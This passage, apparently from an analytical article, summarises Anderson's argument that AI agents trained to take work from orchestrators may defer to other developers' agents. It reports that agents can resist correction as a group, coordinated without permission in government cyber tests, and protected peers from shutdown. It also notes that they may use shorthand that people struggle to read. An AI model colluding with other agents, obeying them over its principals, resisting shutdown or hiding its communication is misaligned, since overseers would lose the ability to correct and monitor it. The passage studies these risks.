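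Deference also removes the problem of trust that makes a deliberate alliance difficult. An agent that follows requests out of habit doesn't need to know its partner's code, expect its partner to choose as it does, or receive a share of the gains. Testing agents one at a time may not reveal this tendency. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that accept correction individually can resist it as a group.

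This could happen between different developers' agents even if their models don't share weights. If both developers trained their models to accept work from an orchestrator, a Claude agent might follow a GPT agent's assignment simply because it resembled the ones it had learned to follow. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but he treats this as unconfirmed. He notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents also coordinated without permission in the UK government's cyber tests, though less seriously than OpenAI's agents did. Similar training could explain this, but so could a general tendency to use whatever help is available. Reports of models protecting a peer from shutdown are ambiguous in the same way, since several companies' models did so without any evident bargain.

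Differences in training could still limit deference across developers. One company's models might follow only requests in the format its own orchestrators use, or might have learned to resist manipulation by outside agents. Anderson also expects subagent training to reward short messages when agents can use only a limited amount of text, which could make the messages harder for people to interpret. If each developer's agents came to use their own shorthand, rival agents might also struggle to understand it.
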